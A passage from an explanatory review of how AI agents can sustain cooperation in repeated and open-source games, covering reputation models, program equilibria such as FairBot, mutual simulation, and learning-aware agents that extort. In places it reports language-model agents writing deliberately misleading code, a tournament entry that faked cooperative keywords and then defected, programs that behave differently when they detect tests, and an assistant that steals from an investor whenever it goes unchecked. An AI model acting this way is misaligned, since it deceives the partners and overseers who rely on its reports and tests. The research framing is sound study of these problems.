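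A noisy signal does less damage when selfish partners can imitate reciprocators. If both agents see the signal in the turn-taking game, they are certain to cooperate for eight rounds after a good signal and six after a bad one, compared with seven without a signal. Even a B with a bad signal can gain by protecting what remains of its reputation.

### What full visibility does

A perfect signal removes that possibility. The table gives the expected scores in the ten-round turn-taking game, again with a 10% chance that B can only play tit-for-tat. In the right-hand column, A sees B's type and both agents know that A sees it.

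| | Type hidden | Type visible |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25.7 | 12 |
| B, if it plays tit-for-tat | 27.5 | 30 |
| B, if selfish | 28 | 10 |

Visibility helps the true reciprocator because A now trusts it to the end. A selfish B loses 18 points because it has no reputation left to protect, so both agents defect throughout. A loses more than half its score despite being better informed. Against fixed types, the same information could only have helped A.

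Heller notes that the committed player in the model of Kreps and colleagues earns less than the uncommitted one, here 27.5 points rather than 28. If higher-scoring types gradually replace the others, reciprocators that nobody can recognise will become rarer, which will reduce the doubt that supports cooperation.

Cooperation collapses in the right-hand column because both agents know that A has seen B's type. Kreps and colleagues also consider a case where A knows B is selfish but B is unsure whether A knows. B imitates tit-for-tat, hoping A is deceived, and A pretends to be deceived because it profits from the cooperation. The same happens if B knows that A knows but A is unsure whether B knows this, and so on through any number of layers. Secretly reading a partner's type therefore has a different effect from reading it openly.

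Cox and colleagues tested the effect of seeing a partner's past play. Their 264 participants played five ten-round turn-taking games, then five more against new partners. In the later games, some first movers could see everything their partner had done in the earlier ones. Participants had not known during the earlier games that anyone would see these records, so they had no reason to behave well to impress later partners.

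First movers cooperated 61% of the time when they could see their partner's record and 53% when they could not. That difference could be chance, but cooperation clearly did not collapse. If it depended on hiding selfishness, these records should have reduced it. The share of first movers who usually opened with cooperation was also higher when they could see the record, at 87% compared with 65%, which is unlikely to be chance.

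Cox and colleagues suggest that people guess when their partner will defect and try to stop cooperating shortly before. If so, a record of defecting only in the last few rounds would reassure them, even though it proves that the partner isn't a tit-for-tat player. The result is evidence against the reputation model as an account of human behaviour. It is weaker evidence about agents that do reason by backward induction, because showing people a record doesn't make it common knowledge that both players are rational.

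Other experiments give the model partial support. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested it directly and found that it predicted behaviour well, though many players with a reputation for cooperating seemed to be genuinely cooperative. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) concluded that neither reputation building nor altruism alone could explain their results. According to Cox and colleagues, only 25% of the individuals in that experiment played as the reputation model predicts.

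Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated the two motives by letting players choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Between a third and two-thirds of the second movers who cooperated did so only when another round would follow. Cox and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kagel and McGee in which two-person teams discussed their moves in private chats. The chats contained many attempts to defect one round before the opponent, but no sign that teams were trying to pass as irrational.

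### Does the result depend on which type the partner might be?

Kreps and colleagues assumed that the unusual type plays tit-for-tat. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games* that the doubt would not sustain cooperation if this type always cooperated instead. A would do best to defect against such a partner, so a selfish B would gain nothing by imitating it.

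Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) turned this into a general objection in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. They proved that a suitable choice of unusual types can support almost any outcome that would be an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. The probability of these types can be arbitrarily small, provided the game is long enough.

In the lopsided deal, one hospital always sends sound stock and the other does so only every second week. If each agent has a 10% chance of being a type that keeps to this deal until someone breaks it and then defects for good, two selfish agents can keep to the deal in equilibrium until about a hundred rounds remain. The theorem shows that such an equilibrium exists, whereas the tit-for-tat result holds in every sequential equilibrium. The theorem still implies that doubt alone favours no particular outcome,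 because the outcome depends on which types the agents suspect each other of being.

Fudenberg and Maskin themselves suggest one reply: judge an equilibrium by how believable the type behind it is. A hospital can more easily believe that its partner's agent reciprocates cooperation than that it insists on cheating every second week. The prediction then depends on evidence about which agents exist, and a type's probability is hard to estimate when it is very small.

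An agent that can only play tit-for-tat seems arbitrary, so Kreps and colleagues also tried a model in which each player suspects that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but so is constant defection. If only one player has this doubt, constant defection is the only equilibrium.

Weinstein and Yildiz got around this limit by constructing rational players who care only about their total points but are unsure of their own payoffs. These players' beliefs leave tit-for-tat as their only reasonable plan. However, the same construction works for every other plan, so it doesn't single out tit-for-tat. Weinstein and Yildiz also proved that if the payoffs can differ only very slightly from those of the prisoner's dilemma, the agents defect throughout, however long the game is.

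Another reply is to allow many types at once, so the result doesn't depend on choosing one. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) does this for a patient player who meets a series of opponents once each. If opponents think the player might be committed to its best fixed strategy, then in any equilibrium it gets nearly as much as it would by publicly committing to that strategy. This guarantees very little in a prisoner's dilemma, because opponents who play only once defect anyway, so the best commitment is to defect too.

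*Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) gives a stronger result for an endless game between two patient players, one much more patient than the other. The less patient player's moves must be slightly noisy, so that accidents occasionally trigger each of its partner's rewards and punishments and so reveal them. The more patient player then gets close to the most it could take while leaving the other barely better off than under constant defection. With the hospitals' payoffs and very little noise, the more patient player gets about 4.3 points a round and the other about 1. Reputation secures the less patient player's cooperation, but the more patient player cooperates only about one round in three.

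Mailath and Samuelson (2013) explain in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that such guarantees also weaken as the two players become more alike, because a reputation usually cannot secure the best outcome for both of them. Two hospitals with equally patient agents therefore cannot count on reputation alone to determine which equilibrium they reach.

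## What changes when agents can read or simulate each other's programs?

Even in a single swap, an agent that can read another's source code can base its move on what the other would do. Suppose each hospital writes a program to handle one swap, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. The hospitals then choose programs instead of moves. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called the equilibria of this game "program equilibria".

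### A program that cooperates only with its copy

The simplest example is a pair of CliqueBots, programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. A hospital that submits any other program against CliqueBot earns at most 1 point instead of 3, so neither side gains by switching. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), at least two authors described such programs in the 1980s.

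A known last round no longer prevents cooperation either. Suppose the contract covers exactly ten swaps, and each hospital submits one program to handle all of them. The programs compare code once, before the first swap. A hospital that wants to defect in the tenth swap must submit a different program, and CliqueBot will then defect from the start. The hospital gets at most 10 points instead of 30. Backward induction assumes that an agent can choose its last move when the last round arrives, but these hospitals choose it in advance, in code that their partner reads. This works only if neither hospital can change its program during the contract.

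CliqueBot is brittle because it compares programs' text rather than their behaviour. Adding a comment to one copy makes both copies defect, as Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). A programmer who writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" has written the same rule in different words, so the text won't match either. A hospital could give its program a list of acceptable partners, but its programmers would have to anticipate every one.

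Looser text comparisons are easy to exploit. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Filan, the interviewer, describes a programming tournament in which many entries cooperated if they found a certain phrase in the opponent's code. Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, recalls that the program that won an earlier tournament contained the words such programs look for but defected anyway.

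Reading each other's code also doesn't determine which equilibrium the hospitals will reach. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. So are two programs that let one hospital cheat some of the time, if each program defects whenever the other's code differs from what was agreed. Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows the same wide range of payoffs as the folk theorem for repeated games.

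### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, no partner can exploit FairBot.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and whether the other will depends on what the other can prove. Mutual defection seems just as consistent as mutual cooperation, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 can be used to prove which one occurs. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.

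1. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will find a proof that its partner cooperates, and will cooperate itself. P is then true.
2. Step 1 follows from the two programs' code, so the proof system can itself prove that if P is provable, P is true.
3. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

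The second step is unusual, because a consistent proof system cannot show in general that everything it proves is true. It can show this for P because the FairBots respond to a proof of cooperation by cooperating, so a proof of P would make P true. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate without identical code, even if their designers used different programming languages or different proof systems.

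A real program cannot search for proofs indefinitely. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop at a set proof length, and two FairBots still cooperate if their limits are long enough. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls this limited FairBot "defect unless proof of cooperation". It also considers a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. With a limit of ten characters, this second program loses to a program that always defects, because even the simplest proof of defection is longer than that. A limit of a billion characters would easily be long enough to find the proof.

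Two copies of the mirror program defect against each other, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain this with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. The programs contain no information about payoffs, so "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels. Swapping the labels turns FairBot into the mirror program, and turns a proof that two FairBots cooperate into an equally long proof that two mirror programs defect. They used the same argument to settle an open problem of Critch and colleagues, showing that when FairBot meets the mirror program and both have the same search limit, FairBot defects and the mirror program cooperates.

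FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it scores 2 points less than it would by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore exploits unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

Whether a program should exploit unconditional cooperators depends on where they come from. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a person with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but people don't feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. Oesterheld replies in Filan's interview that a strategist may have a reason to submit an unconditional cooperator. The strategist could have picked it at random from a series of programs that starts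 with the unconditional cooperator, where each later program cooperates only with partners that would cooperate with the one before. The second program would therefore defect against any program that exploits the first.

A program may also cooperate when its partner can't easily prove that it will. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its partner is the mirror program, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates with FairBot because its search fails. To cooperate in return, FairBot must prove that this search fails, and whether that proof fits within FairBot's length limit is an open question in logic. A hospital that expects partners like FairBot should therefore write a program whose cooperation is easy to prove.

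### Programs that simulate each other

Running the partner's code instead of analysing it is simple if one hospital publishes its program first. That program can run whatever the other hospital submits and copy the result, so the other hospital does best to submit a program that cooperates. But if both hospitals submit such programs, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

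*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) breaks the loop of mutual simulation with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates its partner's response to it and copies that move. If ε is 0.05, each run has a 95% chance of starting another. When the program plays a copy of itself, it therefore sets off an average of 0.95/0.05 = 19 nested simulations, or 20 runs including its own. The innermost run cooperates and each run around it copies that move, so both programs always cooperate.

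A constant defector gets 5 points from this program 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.2. Its hospital would have earned 3 points by submitting Oesterheld's program too. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the defector's average to 1.04 but raises the average number of nested simulations to 99.

Oesterheld likens the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulated move in place of the partner's last one. In the hospitals' game, full cooperation is the best reply to Oesterheld's program only if the chance of simulating, 1 − ε, is at least 2/3, and tit-for-tat likewise needs a continuation probability of at least 2/3 in the repeated game. If ε is 0.05, a program that defects at random one time in ten averages 2.91 points against Oesterheld's program, less than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. If ε is 0.5, it averages 3.05, so it gains by defecting.

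This table shows each program's average score in a single swap against four possible partners.

| Program | Exact copy | Copy with a comment added | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Oesterheld's program, ε = 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs that use proofs can also cooperate with programs that use simulation. One proof-based program cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my partner will too". Oesterheld's simulation-based program either cooperates outright or copies its partner, so the statement is true and easy to prove. Hospitals that choose different methods can therefore still cooperate.

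Simulation becomes harder with three players. A program that simulates both of its partners 95% of the time starts 1.9 new simulations per run on average, so the number of simulations keeps growing. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this by passing the same list of random numbers to every simulation, which makes them all stop at the same depth. But they also prove that simulation cannot support every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem if the players have no shared source of randomness. A player that cheats only occasionally may then escape punishment, because its two partners run different simulations and may not catch it at the same time.

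Simulation may also cost money. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, an investor can run a $7,000 test on an AI assistant. A selfish assistant would steal if the investor never tested it, but if the investor always tested, the assistant would always be honest and the tests would be a waste of money. In equilibrium, the investor tests some of the time and the assistant sometimes cheats. If cheating would take the investor's whole $100,000, the assistant cheats 7% of the time, because at that rate a test saves the investor exactly what it costs on average. The investor still gains overall if honest service is worth more than about $7,500.

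*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* proves that a game in which agents first watch a simulation of themselves playing is strategically equivalent to the same game repeated indefinitely. The simulated agents also watch a simulation before they play, and so on until a simulation fails to start. Each agent sees what happened in the simulations nested inside its own run, as a player in a repeated game sees earlier rounds. It also can't rule out that its own run is a simulation inside another, just as that player can't rule out a further round. The folk theorem therefore applies, so both good and bad equilibria are possible.

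### What agents can do with a partial view

Full access to a partner's code is rare, but agents may know that they share a developer or a code base. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that see only one number, a noisy measure of how much their decision rules differ. Each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the number is at or below it.

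In the main example, cooperating gives the partner 3 points and defecting gives the agent itself 1. The number each agent sees is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. A player who lowers its threshold to 0.9 makes its agent defect 20% of the time, which gains the player 0.2 points. But the gap also makes the partner defect 10% of the time, which loses the player 0.3 points, so the player is better off keeping its threshold at 1.

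Whether this works depends on the payoffs. If the hospitals used the same measure, lowering the threshold to 0.9 would raise a hospital's average from 3 points to 3.08, and cooperation would unravel. A different measure could still sustain cooperation. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that a suitable measure can support any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile partner.

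A measure of similarity can also help players avoid unequal outcomes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that, with a reasonable measure of similarity, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff in symmetric games where each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff. Two agents can hardly count as similar if one regularly cheats the other. Agents don't find this equilibrium easily, though. Neural networks that started from random settings and learned by responding to each other usually ended up defecting, but networks that were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random partners reached partial cooperation.

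Duclaux and colleagues show that a partial view of a partner's program cannot help if each player can always change its program's move without changing what its partner sees. The partner then cannot tell a defector from a cooperator, so it cannot punish defection, and the only equilibrium outcome in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Testing a program on sample cases has the same weakness if the program can tell the tests from the real interaction.

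Duclaux and colleagues also varied visibility directly, in a single-round prisoner's dilemma with eight programs, including FairBot, its mirror image and several simulators. Each program received a signal that removed some fraction of its uncertainty about its partner's identity. It cooperated if the signal made it confident enough that it would cooperate with this partner under full visibility. When programs required 80% confidence, one type of signal supported only mutual defection if it removed 47% of the uncertainty, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 48%. In simulated populations where higher-scoring programs spread, every population reached full cooperation at 48% and above. For full cooperation, programs that required only 50% confidence needed a signal that removed 14% of the uncertainty, while programs that required certainty needed full visibility.

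These thresholds apply to eight particular programs. They also rest on an assumption about the outcomes of a few pairs, which depend on the open question in logic. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears when programs can see a lot, but not at a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues don't prove that a clearer view always helps.

In the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, making types visible destroyed cooperation because a selfish agent could not change its type. In a program game, however, a hospital chooses its program knowing that its partner will read it, so being read gives the hospital a way to commit itself.

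### Can agents read each other in practice?

Most current AI agents run on neural networks, and reading a network's billions of weights doesn't reveal what it will do the way reading a short program does. It may be impossible to prove that such an agent will cooperate. It is also difficult for one network to learn to read another's weights, because it would need to take in a model at least as large as itself. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks to do this.

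Simulation avoids part of the problem but still requires access to the network, and a company may not want to give a trading partner its model. Filan suggests reading the proof results more loosely, as a model of agents with well-founded beliefs about each other, though he is unsure whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for such beliefs. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research on the inner workings of neural networks will reveal features that other agents can use to predict a network's behaviour.

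A more basic objection is that the code an agent shows may not be the code it runs. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code an artificial feature of their model. If a hospital can show CliqueBot but secretly run a program that always defects, its partner sees the same text either way. Under the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues, mutual defection is then the only outcome left in a single swap. Program equilibrium therefore also requires a way to prove which code is running.

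The neural network could instead write a short program to act on its behalf, so that the partner needs to understand only that program. This gives up much of the network's flexibility, but it suits tasks as simple as the hospitals' swaps.

### Language models that write programs for each other

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can read and write such programs. The researchers collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. Some versions had uninformative class names and no comments, so models couldn't rely on a label such as "TitForTat". The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time on these versions and 84% when every name in the code was a random string. Models did worse on strategies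 that make random choices.

An 88% score is not enough for safe cooperation if the errors include defectors that look cooperative. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do much more. Anthropic models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues, including proofs of how pairs of programs play against each other.

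Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model write programs to play each other. Each program played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the hospitals' game and could read its opponent's code. The agents rewrote their programs over ten stages, after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some simply to maximise their score, and some to use deception where it helped.

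The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program, and sometimes copied its logic. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and were the only ones that often wrote code designed to mislead. The purely selfish agents mixed attack and defence. These descriptions are based on classifications of the programs by another language model, GPT-4o. All three kinds did best against cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to the selfish and deceptive ones. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

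The programs relied on their opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler over time, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat that responded to past moves. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from ordinary reciprocity rather than from reading code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to model a population in which more successful kinds of agent become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations made up entirely of cooperative agents or entirely of deceptive agents were both stable. In another game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take coins at the other's expense, selfish agents replaced both other kinds from every starting mix. The model includes only these three kinds of agent, so a population that is stable in it might not withstand a different program.

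## Can learning agents work out whom they face, and does that produce cooperation?

An agent that cannot see its partner's code can still learn from the partner's moves. When the hospital's agent updated its odds after each delivery, it was learning about a partner whose type stayed fixed. If both agents learn, each one's behaviour depends on its conclusions so far about the other. They may not cooperate even when both reach correct conclusions.

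### When both agents learn from each other's moves

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that two learners can come to predict each other. In their endlessly repeated game, each player starts with a probability for every strategy it thinks its partner might use, plays the best reply to those beliefs, and updates them after each round. If each player gives at least some probability to the strategy its partner really uses, a condition they call a grain of truth, both eventually predict the rest of the game accurately and play an equilibrium. The partner may itself be a learner, because a rule for learning and responding is also a strategy.

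The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose the hospitals' swaps never stop, and each agent values each week at 90% of the week before. Each thinks the other either plays grim trigger or always defects. Opening with cooperation instead of defection gains 16 points against grim trigger (30 instead of 14) and loses 1 against constant defection (9 instead of 10), so it is worthwhile if the chance of grim trigger is at least 1 in 17, or about 6%. If both agents initially put that chance at 10%, both play grim trigger, see each other cooperate and go on cooperating. If both put it at 5%, both defect, and each correctly concludes that the other always defects. In both cases, the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth and they learn successfully.

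The condition is also hard for both players to meet at once. Suppose each agent considers only partners whose moves depend on the previous round alone, as tit-for-tat's do. The best plan against an unknown partner of this type is usually to experiment for a while and then settle on whatever works, which requires remembering more than one round. Each agent therefore plays a strategy that the other has ruled out. Both could expand the set of strategies they consider, but the best reply to the larger set may again lie outside it.

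Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proves that this problem arises in many infinitely repeated games. If the players' beliefs are diverse enough in a technical sense, each player's best reply is a strategy its partner had ruled out. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every possible strategy. Beliefs that allow this exist in many of the games Nachbar's result covers.

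Nachbar's result may not apply to the prisoner's dilemma. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the result as assuming that no player has a move that is always at least as good as the alternatives. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is such a move. But this does little for cooperation, because the easiest way for two agents to have correct beliefs in this game is for both to defect and expect constant defection.

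### Language models that guess a strategy and then plan

Language models don't calculate exact best replies, and their answers are partly random. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) shows that such agents can still reach an equilibrium without special training. Kang's agent samples one guess about its partner's strategy from its current beliefs, then plans the best reply to that guess.

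If payoffs run from 0 to 1, this randomness lowers the agent's expected payoff by at most the chance that two independent guesses would differ. An agent that is 90% sure of one strategy and gives 10% to another loses at most 0.18. At 99% the limit is about 0.02, so the randomness matters less as the agent learns.

Kang calls agents "reasonably reasoning" if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their plans eventually become close to the best reply. Kang's theorem is that play between such agents eventually comes close to an equilibrium of the remaining game. It assumes that the game never ends, that everyone sees every move, and that the game is outside a certain class of adversarial games, which includes games such as rock-paper-scissors but not the prisoner's dilemma. For agents that guess their partner's strategy and then plan, the true strategy must also be on a finite list, and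 the moves played must eventually rule out every strategy on the list that would call for a different plan.

That last condition fails easily in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that keeps cooperating can't tell whether its partner is a pushover or a grim-trigger agent, although the two call for different plans. Kang's simulations avoided this problem by using short lists of candidate strategies, in which every wrong strategy eventually predicts a move that the partner doesn't make.

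Kang tested the theory on pairs of agents running Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. Each pair played at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of another round after that. Some agents chose a move directly, others predicted the partner's next move and then chose, and others inferred the partner's whole strategy and simulated their options. The table shows how often play in the prisoner's dilemma matched each target in rounds 190 to 200, averaged over 20 runs.

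| Method | Any equilibrium moves | Cooperative plan named in the prompt | Named plan, payoffs not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Predict the next move, then choose | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| Infer the strategy, then plan | 100% | 99.5% | 72.7% |

The first column counts mutual defection as a success. For the second column, the prompt described a cooperative plan with a three-round punishment for cheating and told each agent to expect its partner to follow that plan. The 99.5% therefore shows that agents that plan ahead can cooperate once they expect cooperation, but not that they would come to expect it by watching each other. The failure of the middle method fits Kang's theory, because an agent that considers only the next move always does better by defecting.

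### Learning how the partner learns

Most game-playing neural networks learn by trial and error, adjusting their weights to favour moves that have scored better. A naive learner treats its partner as a fixed part of its surroundings. Two naive learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting, because neither accounts for how its own moves affect what the other learns.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, a training method in which an agent accounts for how its behavior affects what its partner learns. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' settings, and let V₁ be the first agent's score. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the partner would make next to improve the partner's own score. This change depends on θ₁, so punishing defection can raise the first agent's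 score by making the partner learn to defect less. Most pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, while pairs of naive learners defected.

LOLA's basic form needs access to the partner's settings, although *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that another version estimates them. LOLA also assumes that the partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet, as *COLA* (2022) points out. It was unclear why this mistaken assumption led to cooperation until *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offered an explanation based on extortion.

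Extortion is play that makes cooperating the partner's best reply while taking the larger share of the gain. Suppose one hospital's agent follows these rules:

- After mutual cooperation, it cooperates eight times in nine.
- After its partner has cheated it, it cooperates half the time.
- After it has cheated a cooperating partner, it cooperates a third of the time.
- After mutual defection, it always defects.

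In the long run, a partner that always cooperates with the extorter gets 2.25 points a round, while one that always defects gets 1. A naive learner will therefore learn to cooperate, even though the extorter then gets 3.5 points a round. Compared with mutual defection, where each gets 1 point, the extorter gains twice as much as the learner.

Meulemans and colleagues trained agents whose memory covered many games with the same partner, so they could respond to how that partner was learning. These agents learned to extort naive learners, even if they started out always defecting. When two extorters then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

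The hospital example suggests why. Two agents that both follow the extorter's rules end up in permanent defection, because each demands twice the other's gain and only a gain of zero satisfies both. Either agent could raise its average from 1 point to 2.25 by always cooperating, so each puts pressure on the other to cooperate more. In the simulations, both agents become cooperative, but this argument alone doesn't rule out one agent giving way while the other keeps extorting it.

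Learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with one another when their training partners included both naive learners and other learning-aware agents, but they continued to defect when they trained only with one another. Naive learners respond visibly to reward and punishment, which gave the learning-aware agents a reason to try something other than defection.

The same two pressures explain how LOLA agents behave. If a LOLA agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, its imagined partner stays close to the real one, which is also trying to extort it, and the pair learns to cooperate. If it looks many steps ahead, the imagined partner becomes a naive learner that the agent can extort. The two agents then try to extort each other, and both score poorly.

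Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified two-player version of a Melting Pot game, in which players harvest apples but must also clean a river for the apples to grow. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly with one another than agents trained by earlier methods did. They got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the earlier methods.

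### Agents that must infer who their partner is

Training of this kind still needs two sorts of agent, one that learns quickly and one that can watch it learn. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that a single sort of agent can play both roles. Within a game, it adapts by in-context inference, working out its partner's strategy from the moves so far with no change to its weights. This makes it a fast learner that others can extort. Training changes its weights between games, and over many games it can learn to extort others.

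Their agents were small neural networks that played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both agents scored 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected, while a lone defector scored 2 and its partner lost 1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agents were not told which kind of partner they faced.

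Weis and colleagues used two training methods. The first was A2C, a standard form of trial-and-error learning. In the second, the network learned to predict how games unfold and compared its possible moves by simulating the next 15 rounds. They ran the three versions of the experiment in the table below with ten random seeds each, and both methods produced the same outcomes.

| Training partners | What the agent knew about its partner at the start | Play between learning agents |
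|---|---|---|
| Learners and random fixed strategies | Nothing | Cooperation |
| Learners and random fixed strategies | A fixed partner's five probabilities, or that the partner was a learner | Mutual defection |
| One other learner only | Always the same partner | Mutual defection |

Weis and colleagues trace the cooperation to a chain of causes, which they tested one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify each partner during the game and switch to the best reply.
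2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, holding back cooperation until the frozen agent adapted by cooperating more. It averaged about 0.9 points a round with the prediction method and 1.25 with A2C.
3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other within a game, and training then reinforced the change.

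The third step worked less reliably with A2C. Pairs of A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some later went back to defecting, depending on the random seed. In the full experiment, however, early A2C agents followed the same sequence as the others. Both partners attempted extortion at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on. The agents mostly defected when they identified a fixed partner that did not reciprocate.

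Knowing the partner's identity could prevent cooperation. An agent that receives a fixed partner's five probabilities can choose its best reply from the first round, so it doesn't need to learn to adapt during the game. If it also knows when it faces a learner, it can develop a separate strategy for learners. Two agents that don't adapt to each other have nothing to gain from extortion, and without the pressure of extortion both keep defecting.

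The agents saw a fixed partner's entire strategy, but all they knew about another learner was that it was one, so they could not tell whether it would return cooperation. The result is therefore only limited evidence that agents cooperate better when they know less about each other. The programs that read each other's code can tell whether a partner will return cooperation, and they can use that information to cooperate even in a single round.

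The experiment shows which strategies training finds, rather than which strategies can be equilibria. If the game had no known end and another round were likely enough, two agents that both played grim trigger, and knew this about each other, would be in equilibrium. The labelled agents did not find such strategies, but another training method or starting point might. The fixed length also complicates the comparison, because backward induction leads to defection with or without labels. Weis and colleagues used 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, arguing that networks this small would behave as if the game had no end.

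This result resembles the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which revealing a selfish agent's type also destroys cooperation. But agents in that model stop cooperating because they reason backwards from a known last round, whereas the agents in this experiment fail to learn a skill. The experiment compares only no label with a complete one, so it doesn't show how agents would play with a partial one. It also covers only one two-player game, with one kind of fixed partner in one proportion. It is an open question whether large language models, whose training data already includes many kinds of behaviour, would respond to labels in the same way.

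### Inferring what a partner values

The agents so far care only about their own points. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent with different preferences, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its partner's payoff in proportion to its belief that the partner has the same preferences. With one partner, its utility is

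own payoff + (probability that the partner is a Bayesian Reciprocator) × (partner's payoff).

Suppose Bob can give up 1 point so that Alice gains 3. If Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator, he does so whenever he thinks the chance that Alice is one too is above 1/3. He starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she is, a 25% chance that she is selfish, and a 25% chance that she is an altruist who always values others' payoffs fully, so he gives at first. As he becomes surer that she is a Bayesian Reciprocator, he is willing to give up more to provide the same benefit.

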